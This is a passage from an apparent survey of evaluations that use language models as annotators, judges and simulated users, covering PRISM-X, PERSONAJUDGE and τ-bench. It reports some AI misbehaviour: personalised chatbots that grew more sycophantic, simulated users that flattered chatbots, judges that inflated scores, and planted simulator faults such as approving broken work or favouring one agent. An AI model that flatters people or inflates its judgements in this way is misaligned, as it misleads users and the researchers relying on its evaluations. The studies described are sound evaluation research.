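Besides checking the labels, Lee and colleagues had six people, including clinical experts and people who had experienced panic attacks, compare the finished chatbot's conversations with those of three others. Overall, they clearly preferred it to two specialised counselling models, but its lead over GPT-4o was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). These comparisons are better evidence about the chatbot than the 50 pairs, although the conversations were with a simulated client.

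### Tests for replacing an annotator

A formal test can replace the vague question of whether 65% or 88% is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a language model is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person. Their test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one person aside.
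2. On each item, compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people's labels.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. The model beats the person if its rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
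5. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models tested passed with some choice of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, the task most like ordinary preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o would have passed a simple comparison of these percentages, but with the basic prompt it beat none of the three experts. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, so this may reflect too little data rather than a worse annotator.

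This test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item and measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures again. The model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of repeated samples. In MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, human agreement is 0.28 and disagreement is 0.72. Disagreement may therefore rise by about 0.07, which lets agreement fall to about 0.21.

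In one check, on images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) when prompted to reason step by step. Choosing the best prompt for each case raised this to 95 (47%), but that figure is somewhat inflated because each extra prompt is another chance to pass by luck.

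Results depended heavily on the dataset. Putting Gemini 3.1 Pro on the MultiPref panel raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. On a dataset about persuasion, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06, and no model passed the test. Good results on one kind of judgement therefore don't justify skipping the test on another.

A pass can also be least informative on preference data, because human annotators may barely agree with each other. Human agreement was only 0.12 on preferences between generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, because agreement was already too low to drop much further. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that threshold, but most of their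 datasets of preferences between generated outputs do not.

Passing also shows only that a model can stand in for a typical member of the group. In another simulation, a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different views, and a model that followed the larger group usually passed. Such a model would not help predict someone from the smaller group, let alone a particular individual, as the personas in *PRISM-X* were meant to do. A test based on human labels also cannot reveal a mistake that the model shares with people.

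These tests wouldn't necessarily catch the problem that Dubois and colleagues found. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised agreement above the human level, which counts as a good result under the standard test. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. That version might also miss the problem, because AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotators agreed with people only about as often as another person did, so one of them could probably have replaced a person on a panel without changing agreement much. The GPT-4 annotators were unusually consistent with themselves, which mattered because a single prompt had supplied every label. To find that out, Dubois and colleagues had to train on both human and GPT-4 labels and watch for the point where people stopped liking the results.

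## Personalised models judged by people and by their simulated counterparts

A personalised chatbot succeeds only if its own user likes the result, so predicting a typical annotator's preferences is not enough, yet researchers seldom ask the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language technology. All 31 used offline tests, 18 of them with synthetic user data, and only two also ran studies with real end users.

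The survey team had also built a personalised research assistant, which did well on 16 automated measures with synthetic users. In interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73% of its output, but they pointed out nine common problems that none of the measures had detected, such as suggestions that were too narrow. When four language models tried to predict these users' verdicts, they did no better than always guessing "liked". These models only judged what the assistant had produced for the real users, whereas the *PRISM-X* researchers also had a language model take each participant's place and hold the conversations itself.

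### Four chatbots and the people who trained them

The experiment builds on PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. Each person also described their values and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to judge four chatbots, all versions of Meta's Llama:

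- The generic model had no further training.
- The pooled model learned from everyone's PRISM preferences through ordinary DPO.
- The personalised model learned from the same preferences, but also learned a separate set of numbers for each person.
- The prompted model was a generic model with a description of the user in its prompt. Some participants' descriptions contained only demographics, while others added a summary of their past preferences written by GPT-4o.

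The personalised model represents each person as a weighted mixture of ten shared components. The mixture takes the form of ten artificial tokens placed before the conversation. Training minimised the average of two DPO losses, one calculated with the person's own tokens and one with a generic user's tokens.

Each participant completed four rounds, each on a different topic: any subject, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw replies from four chatbots under anonymous labels in random positions, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100.

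The two-year gap could have made the training data out of date, but 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected what they wanted.

### A clear gain from training and a small one from personalisation

| Model | Favourite first reply | Estimated chance of ranking first after the conversation | Rating compared with generic | Average first reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
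| Personalised | 31.8% | 31% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 30% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 22% | – | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 17% | −3.6 | 262 |

(The 355 characters are a joint average for the two trained models.)

People clearly preferred the models trained on PRISM, but training on each individual's preferences added little to training on everyone's. The rankings imply that the personalised model would beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 53%. The gap of 1.5 rating points between them was statistically significant, but the gap in first-place rankings was not. Describing the user in the prompt made the chatbot less popular, although the researchers used small models and did not optimise the prompts.

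Much of this pattern is related to reply length. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied a participant's odds of choosing it by 1.57. Before adjustment for length, the personalised model's odds of ranking first were 1.70 times the generic model's, and the pooled model's were 1.60 times. After adjustment, both figures were 1.19, and the prompted model's disadvantage disappeared.

The researchers take the personalised model's remaining lead over the generic one as a sign that individual training does more than lengthen replies. But the pooled model keeps the same lead on this measure, so individual training can't explain it. Results on the other measures support personalisation more strongly. Among first replies, only the personalised model stayed ahead of the generic one after the adjustment, and in ratings it kept about half of its 1.5-point lead over the pooled model.

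The trained models were also more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people and agreed with them too readily. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation for sycophancy on a scale of 1 to 10, and the trained models averaged half a point higher. Among replies of equal length, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points. Specific, concrete content had a stronger association, at 4.9 rating points. The ratings therefore measure what people like after a few minutes, which may not be what serves them well over months of use.

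### GPT-4o in the participants' place

GPT-4o then ranked the same chatbots using a persona for each participant, which included the participant's statement of what they wanted from AI. In the Sim-Judgement condition, it read the participant's own conversations. In Sim-Dynamic, it held new ones with the same instructions and number of turns. After excluding rounds with technical errors, the researchers could compare 1,855 human rankings with their simulated counterparts.

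Each chatbot's estimated chance of ranking first with simulated users correlated closely with its chance with people, at 0.99 in Sim-Judgement and 0.98 in Sim-Dynamic. But each correlation is based on only four chatbots, and the two trained models were well ahead of the others. The average length of a chatbot's first replies, shown in the table above, also correlates with the human results at 0.99, and it can be measured in characters without any simulated users.

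The correlation also hides the comparison that matters most to personalisation researchers, the one between the pooled and personalised models. Sim-Judgement ranked the pooled model higher, the reverse of the human order, though the human result was too close to a tie to call this a plain mistake. Sim-Dynamic ranked all four chatbots in the same order as people did, but this may have been luck because the top two were so close. As in AlpacaFarm, the simulation recovered large differences between methods. It couldn't settle the small difference between the top two, which 530 people couldn't settle with much confidence either.

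In a much smaller experiment, simulated users and people produced different results for two personalisation methods. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had users edit article summaries to suit an audience such as young children, while a system tried to learn from the edits. When GPT-4o played the users, both methods beat an unpersonalised baseline after a single edited summary. With people, only one method improved between the first summary and the last.

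This is weak evidence about the methods, because Gröner and Chiou kept only 30 of their 76 recruits and the improvement came from a group of eight who seem mostly to have deleted sentences. The simulated users edited differently. Their edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

### How often the simulator found a person's favourite

An overall ranking can be right even if the simulator is wrong about most individuals, because errors in different directions cancel out. *PRISM-X* therefore also measured how often GPT-4o's top choice matched the participant's in the same round. The two matched in 40.1% of rounds in Sim-Judgement and 32.3% in Sim-Dynamic, compared with the 25% expected from picking one of the four chatbots at random.

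No simulator should be expected to reach 100%, since people don't fully agree with themselves. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by the same participant's ratings, and the top choice matched in 68.8% of rounds. With this self-consistency baseline as the ceiling, a simulator's share of the possible gain over chance is

share = (simulator's accuracy − chance) / (self-consistency − chance)

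For Sim-Judgement, this share is (40.1 − 25) / (68.8 − 25), or 34%. For Sim-Dynamic, it is (32.3 − 25) / (68.8 − 25), or 17%. Using the whole ranking instead of the top choice gives slightly higher shares, 39% and 19%.

These percentages depend on what counts as chance and what counts as the ceiling. Someone who knew nothing about a participant would be right about 31% of the time by always guessing the personalised model. Using 31% instead of 25% as chance lowers Sim-Judgement's share to 24% and Sim-Dynamic's to 3%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Sim-Dynamic's choices did carry some information about the participants', because they matched more often than the 26% or so expected from unrelated choices spread over the four chatbots in the same proportions.

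However, the ceiling is probably too high for Sim-Dynamic, because participants gave their rankings and ratings one after the other, about the same conversations, whereas Sim-Dynamic judged new ones. A fairer test would have people talk to all four chatbots again and check whether they chose the same favourite. If they did so only half the time, Sim-Dynamic's share would be 29% instead of 17%.

Participants' behaviour was also not a good guide to their preferences. Signals such as which chatbot they wrote to first, or how much they typed, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. GPT-4o identified the favourite from the transcripts about as often.

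A language-model judge shows a similar weakness on the original PRISM data. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the judge's scores for the replies people chose and rejected differ by only about 5 points, while people's own ratings differ by about 28.

### The first chatbot on the list

One cause of the individual errors is unrelated to the participants. The researchers randomised the order of the chatbots, so each position should have received about 25% of the first places.

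| Position | People | Sim-Judgement | Sim-Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

In Sim-Dynamic, the first chatbot in the prompt was six times as likely to win as the last, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order when ranking. People mildly preferred the last position.

Randomisation protects the overall result, because every chatbot benefits from the first position equally often. Individual predictions are still affected, because when position determines the simulator's choice, that choice matches the participant's favourite only by luck. If a developer always listed their own model first, the overall result would be misleading too. Asking for each ranking in several orders and averaging the answers would probably reduce the problem, but would require a few more calls to the model.

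### Polite strangers with the same few subjects

The simulated users also talked about different topics from people, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK, which safety-trained models tend to avoid. People were also the only ones to discuss events after GPT-4o's training data ended.

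Simulated users also resembled one another much more than people did. The researchers measured how far apart each pair of users' messages were in meaning, then compared the distribution of distances between people with the distribution between simulated users. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the difference was above 0.90 in every type of conversation. Simulated users' conversations were most alike when they were about emotional wellbeing, the topic on which people's conversations varied most.

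The simulated users' wrong rankings do not seem to come from raising the wrong subjects. In a third condition, the simulated user received the participant's real opening message and continued from there. It still matched the participant's favourite only about 32% of the time, and its overall ranking became slightly worse, with the generic and prompted models swapped.

The differences in style were large too. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

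| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Seeking a relationship with the chatbot | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Repeating details of the persona | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The simulated users were prompted to write short, casual messages, but they still wrote polished prose, praised the chatbot and recited their own profiles. GPT-5.4 was less consistent when scoring the naturalness of simulated users than when scoring the other traits, but the five-point gap is too large for that to explain. The chatbots' replies were also more flattering, specific and opinionated with simulated users than with people.

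These differences affect how a conversation develops. With people, when a user's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the trained chatbots' next reply scored 0.15 points higher on average, after allowing for the chatbot's previous score. With simulated users, the next reply scored 0.08 points lower. Relationship-seeking showed the same reversal, at 0.14 and −0.08. The effects are small and only correlational, and the simulated users' much higher starting level may partly explain the reversal. But a developer who used these simulated users to check whether flattery escalates would conclude that the chatbot corrects itself, when with people the two sides encourage each other. Simulated conversations can therefore give a wrong account of how users and chatbots influence each other, even when they rank the chatbots correctly.

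GPT-4o was much closer to the participants in the qualities it rewarded. Length, sycophancy and specific content predicted first place to a similar degree for simulated users and for people. The trained models had more of all three, which probably explains why the simulated users reproduced the overall ranking so well.

### What a person's own past judgements add

GPT-4o had participants' descriptions of themselves but none of their earlier ratings. *PERSONAJUDGE* tests whether earlier ratings help. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could also answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 judgements. A language model was given up to eight of an annotator's judgements and predicted others by the same person. Some versions also included the annotator's clicks and reading times, or the reasons the annotator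 gave aloud while watching a replay of their session.

| Accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the annotator | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Eight past judgements with spoken reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The researchers recommend this version after trying 64 combinations of model, examples and extra information. Averaged over all 64, the improvement was only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Spoken reasons helped the most but took about five times as long to collect as the records of clicks and reading times. Those records tended to make predictions worse.

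Some of the improvement was specific to the individual. Using an annotator's own examples instead of another annotator's improved predictions by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. However, the method did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent answer. This rule is also personalised, but it uses only how often the person chooses each option and ignores the replies being compared.

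In about a fifth of judgements, an annotator disagreed with the majority. The method predicted 36% to 37% of these correctly. A random choice among three answers would get a third of them right, while a predictor based on the majority, the comparison the researchers stress, would get none. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict. An individual simulator would be most useful for these people, since a simulation of the average person already works fairly well for everyone else.

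The annotators did not judge the same pairs again later, so there is no self-consistency baseline to show whether 58% is close to the best any simulator could achieve or far below it.

Past ratings also helped in a study of 321 Japanese high-school students, who rated feedback on their answers to biology questions. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without example ratings, the predictions for individual students mostly correlated with the real ratings at around 0.1. Giving the models six of the student's own past ratings raised the correlation to as much as 0.479. Some of this gain may come from learning how generously a student rates, which would not help in an experiment like *PRISM-X*, where the simulator has to rank options for one person.

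A system can also turn a person's past choices into a written persona. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this with PRISM data, and the personas significantly improved the predictions of prompted judges. They improved trained reward models only slightly, perhaps because training had already captured much of the same information.

### Newer judges and trained simulators

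*PRISM-X* acknowledges that its simulation method, a persona prompt for GPT-4o, is common but fairly simple, and not the best possible. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much more capable models are now available.

A more capable model may not solve the problem. Furuhashi and colleagues found that GPT-5's predictions for the students as a group correlated with the real averages at 0.64, even when the model had no information about the students. Its predictions for individuals remained poor unless it saw past ratings. In survey simulation, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that using more capable models did not fix failures at the individual level.

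Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, as judges of personalised replies. Their three human annotators considered 54.6% of these replies no better than generic ones, and every model judge gave higher average scores than the annotators did. The best judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so there may not have been much agreement for a judge to match. The inflated scores are the more serious problem, because they can make personalisation look useful when people see no improvement. But the annotators were not the users the replies were personalised for, so they may have missed benefits that only those users would notice.

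Another approach is to train the simulator on data from real users. The system in *HumanLM* (2026) first describes the user's state of mind, such as beliefs and emotions, and then writes a response based on that description. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that fit what the real user said. On data from 26,000 users, a language-model judge scored the system's responses 16.3% higher than the best alternative's. In a separate study with 111 participants, its responses also ranked first for similarity to the participants' own.

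Those results make it a promising candidate, but writing like someone is different from predicting which of four chatbots they would prefer. *PRISM-X* provides its paired human and simulated data, so anyone with a stronger simulator can test it on the same people and see how much it improves on 40.1%.

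## Simulated users in conversation

Engineers tested conversational systems on simulated users long before language models existed. In the 1990s they wrote programs that played the user in conversations with spoken dialogue systems, and by 2006 there were enough statistical versions for Schatzmann and colleagues to publish a survey. Researchers in search and recommendation also adopted simulated users. A simulated user can make the same request to every version of a system, which a person can't do without remembering the last attempt.

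This older work produced one test of whether a simulator talks and acts like users and another of whether it ranks systems as users do. Zhang and Balog applied both to conversational film recommenders in 2020.

### Sounding like a user and judging like one

The second test normally requires real users to supply the correct ranking. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes a method by Labhishetty and Zhai that avoids this requirement. It uses testers, which are sets of systems whose order is known in advance, such as a search engine and a deliberately weakened copy of it. A simulator passes a tester if it puts the systems in the expected order, and the share of testers it passes measures its reliability.

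Some testers may be unreliable, because a change meant to weaken a system may have no effect, so a later version of the method scores simulators and testers together. A simulator scores high if it passes reliable testers, and a tester scores high if reliable simulators pass it. An algorithm updates the two sets of scores in turn. This is clever but somewhat circular, because simulators with a common fault would raise the score of any tester that shares it.

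In *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied the method to dialogue. They created weaker systems, for example by hiding part of the conversation from them, and separately measured how closely the simulator's replies resembled people's.

A simulator can pass one test and fail the other because the tests detect different mistakes. Suppose a simulated customer is so helpful that every system's success rate is ten percentage points higher than it would be with people. The customer is unrealistic, but the ranking is unaffected. Another simulator might write exactly like a person but thank the system and leave no matter what response it gets. It would pass for human, but the researcher couldn't use it to find out which system is better.

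*SimEval-IR* (2026) measured how strongly the realism of simulated users is related to how well they rank search systems. It reports ranking agreement as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The right order came from stored relevance judgements, not from live users. Simulators that took a document's relevance into account scored at least 0.77 on all four datasets. With ten systems, a score of 0.77 means that about 40 of the 45 pairs are in the right order. A simulator that considered only a result's position on the page did no better than chance on three of the four datasets. Simulators whose clicks looked more like real users' also tended to rank systems better. The correlation was 0.75 on one dataset but only 0.43 when that dataset was combined with another, which means realism accounted for less than a fifth of the variation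 in ranking agreement across the two.

### How τ-bench works

Language models made it possible to simulate customers who can discuss almost anything, and AI agents that handle customer requests needed such customers for testing. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built what became one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each runs as follows:

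1. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The shop's database has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. A second language model, originally GPT-4, receives a private instruction saying who it is and what it wants. It then opens the conversation.
3. The two exchange messages. The agent can use its tools at any point, but the simulated customer sees only the messages.
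4. The simulated customer sends a stop signal when it considers the matter finished.
5. A program compares the final database with the single correct result and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, makes no other changes, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

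The instruction has to allow only one correct outcome. If it left out how Mei wants her refund, the simulated customer might choose a different method each time, and the database would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each instruction, ran it with an agent, looked for ambiguities and rewrote it until they found none.

They also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate is

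pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75% but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

Scoring is fast and objective because nobody has to judge the conversation. But the score depends on the simulated customer, because an agent's job is easier when the customer volunteers an order number or patiently accepts a wrong answer. Yao and colleagues describe their simulated customers as realistic. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested that claim by having people play the customer.

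### 451 people play the customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 in both cases. Afterwards, the participants and the language models answered the same survey questions about the agent.

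For each measurable habit, such as the share of messages containing "please" or "thanks", the researchers compared the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical figures score 100. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
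| Uncertain wording | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Its similarity is 7 for short messages and 48 for politeness. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two percentages being compared, so 1% against 3% scores the same as 20% against 60%. A rare habit can therefore lower the average as much as a common one.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the agent succeeded on the same tasks with simulated customers as with people. They sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

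calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success with simulator − success with people|

Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent succeeds on 40% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones with a simulator, but on 50% and 80% with people. Its overall success rate is 65% in both cases, yet the calibration error is 10 points because it uses absolute differences, which don't cancel. Using absolute differences also means the calibration error doesn't show whether the simulator was too easy or too hard.

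The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four measure how similar simulated users are to people in communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth is 100 × (1 − calibration error), and the sixth is 100 × (1 − average error in the survey ratings). People compared with other people scored 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

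About two-thirds of this gap comes from communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45 and people scored 87, and from survey ratings, where they scored 74 and 97. The human score for ratings is surprisingly high, given that each person had a separate conversation and opinions of a customer service agent vary. If that score is based on averages over many people while the simulators' score is based on individual conversations, the measured gap in ratings is too large.

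More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Models fine-tuned to imitate people did not do well either. A version of HumanLM, which had produced the most lifelike responses in its own user study, came last with 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models couldn't follow complicated instructions well enough to play these customers.

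### An easy customer and a generous judge

One task involved returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, after an error, typed a user ID and the postcode again. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

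Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, and it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The true difference in difficulty may be larger, because they used a language model to remove participants who did not play their role well enough, and some of those people were probably confused or careless in the way real customers are.

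Simulated customers also rated the agent too highly in the survey. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations that people had held, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did, on a scale only two points wide. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. It scored the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task, so it mainly overrated the experience of dealing with the agent.

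The benchmark's own scoring did not match people's opinions well either. In 71% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues conclude that requiring an exact match with the database misses much of what customers care about. That is partly true, but customers cannot see the database, so a customer will leave satisfied if an agent says it has cancelled their order but has actually cancelled a different one. The benchmark would be correct to count that conversation as a failure.

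Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. For 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini received instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain wording rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the model used even more dashes. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

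### Errors by task and by speaker

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They first changed only the model playing the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nine points between two agents would look like real progress, yet here the agent was the same. (The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, which the researchers could not rule out.)

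They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. To set the levels, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counted the successes, from zero to five. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each completed four tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The largest discrepancies were on the hardest tasks and on those with a simulated success rate of 60%. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. On the tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

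Results also depended on who the participant was. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
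| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 19 points, though only 22 of the Vernacular English speakers were that old. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details when working with Vernacular English speakers. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race or other differences between the groups.

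The differences between countries are less certain. Each country's group had about 40 people and therefore about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of roughly five points by chance. The gap between Kenya and Nigeria is not evidence of a real difference, and Seshadri and colleagues found no significant difference in success between countries.

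Prompts intended to improve the fit reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. An instruction to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for Vernacular English speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for Standard English speakers. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but the Kenyan equivalent increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. Without human data, a developer would not have known which changes to keep.

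### Whether simulation flatters the agent

Zhou and colleagues report that simulated customers make agents look better than they are. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers make agents look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These results conflict much less than they seem to.

Much of the difference comes from how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty. Their hardest tasks are those on which the agent failed in all five simulated runs, so the success rate with people could only match or exceed the simulated rate of zero. The agent probably failed some of these tasks by bad luck. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs has an expected success rate of 14%. On this assumption, even a perfect simulator would average about 14% if run again on the same tasks, which would make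 the first runs look too pessimistic. This could explain nearly half of the 30.8%.

The same reasoning explains very little of the error on moderate tasks. Three successes in five imply an expected rate of 57%, still far above the 39% seen with people. The "less polite" experiment suggests that the levels are unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when the researchers added that one instruction and reran the simulation.

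The choice of three tasks per level fixed the average simulated success rate across all six levels at 50.0%. The American participants' rate was 45.2%, so simulation overestimated the agent's success by about five points overall. It overestimated success by eleven points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but did not overestimate it for speakers of Standard American English.

Zhou and colleagues used every task rather than an equal number at each difficulty level, and they measured difficulty by the average over all their simulators, which is less sensitive to the luck of a few runs. It may also matter that they kept the personalities in the instructions, such as Mei Davis's sadness, while Seshadri and colleagues removed them, and that they tested a much stronger agent. Together, the studies suggest that simulated customers are usually too easy, by an amount that depends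 on the simulator and on which people the agent will serve. The studies don't show that agents do better than expected on hard tasks in general.

### Faults that a realism score misses

A high realism score may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In a separate project, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested these scores by planting faults in a simulator. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like web apps and games, and replayed them with a language model in place of the user. They then damaged the simulator in ten ways, for example by making it pursue a different goal, approve broken work or favour a particular agent.

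The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults, while three other sets of measures detected five or six. An index built from averages such as words per message will not fall when a user asks for the wrong product in the usual number of words. But the comparison puts the index at a disadvantage, because a set of measures counted as detecting a fault if any one of them fell, and the index had only one score that could fall. The researchers' own set detected all ten faults, but this is less impressive because they had also chosen the faults.

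None of the four existing sets detected favouritism, the fault that most directly corrupts a comparison between agents. Some faults improved the scores. For example, the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users, so cutting its conversations short made them look more realistic by some measures.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six working simulators and found that the one whose ranking of agents agreed best with the ranking from real users' reactions was not the most faithful to those users. So with current language models, the simulator that does best on one of the older literature's two tests still may not do best on the other.

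### The range of user behaviour

Averages can also hide a lack of variety. A simulator could match people's average politeness by being mildly polite every time, even though some people are effusive and others are curt. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole range of behaviour of 24 simulators with that of real users. The real users' behaviour came from 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and a chatbot.

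Each simulator received the goals of real users and held its own conversations. A language model then described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, including how the user made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. Software turned the descriptions into points in space, with similar ones close together, and divided the points into 500 clusters. If 3% of real users but 0.1% of simulated users fall in a cluster of curt one-line commands, the simulator is missing that behaviour, and if the figures are reversed, the simulator is inventing it.

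The researchers summarised the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups are spread over the clusters in the same way. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator for coding, differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. It missed terse, businesslike and commanding users, and added enthusiastic ones who said hello, goodbye and thank you.

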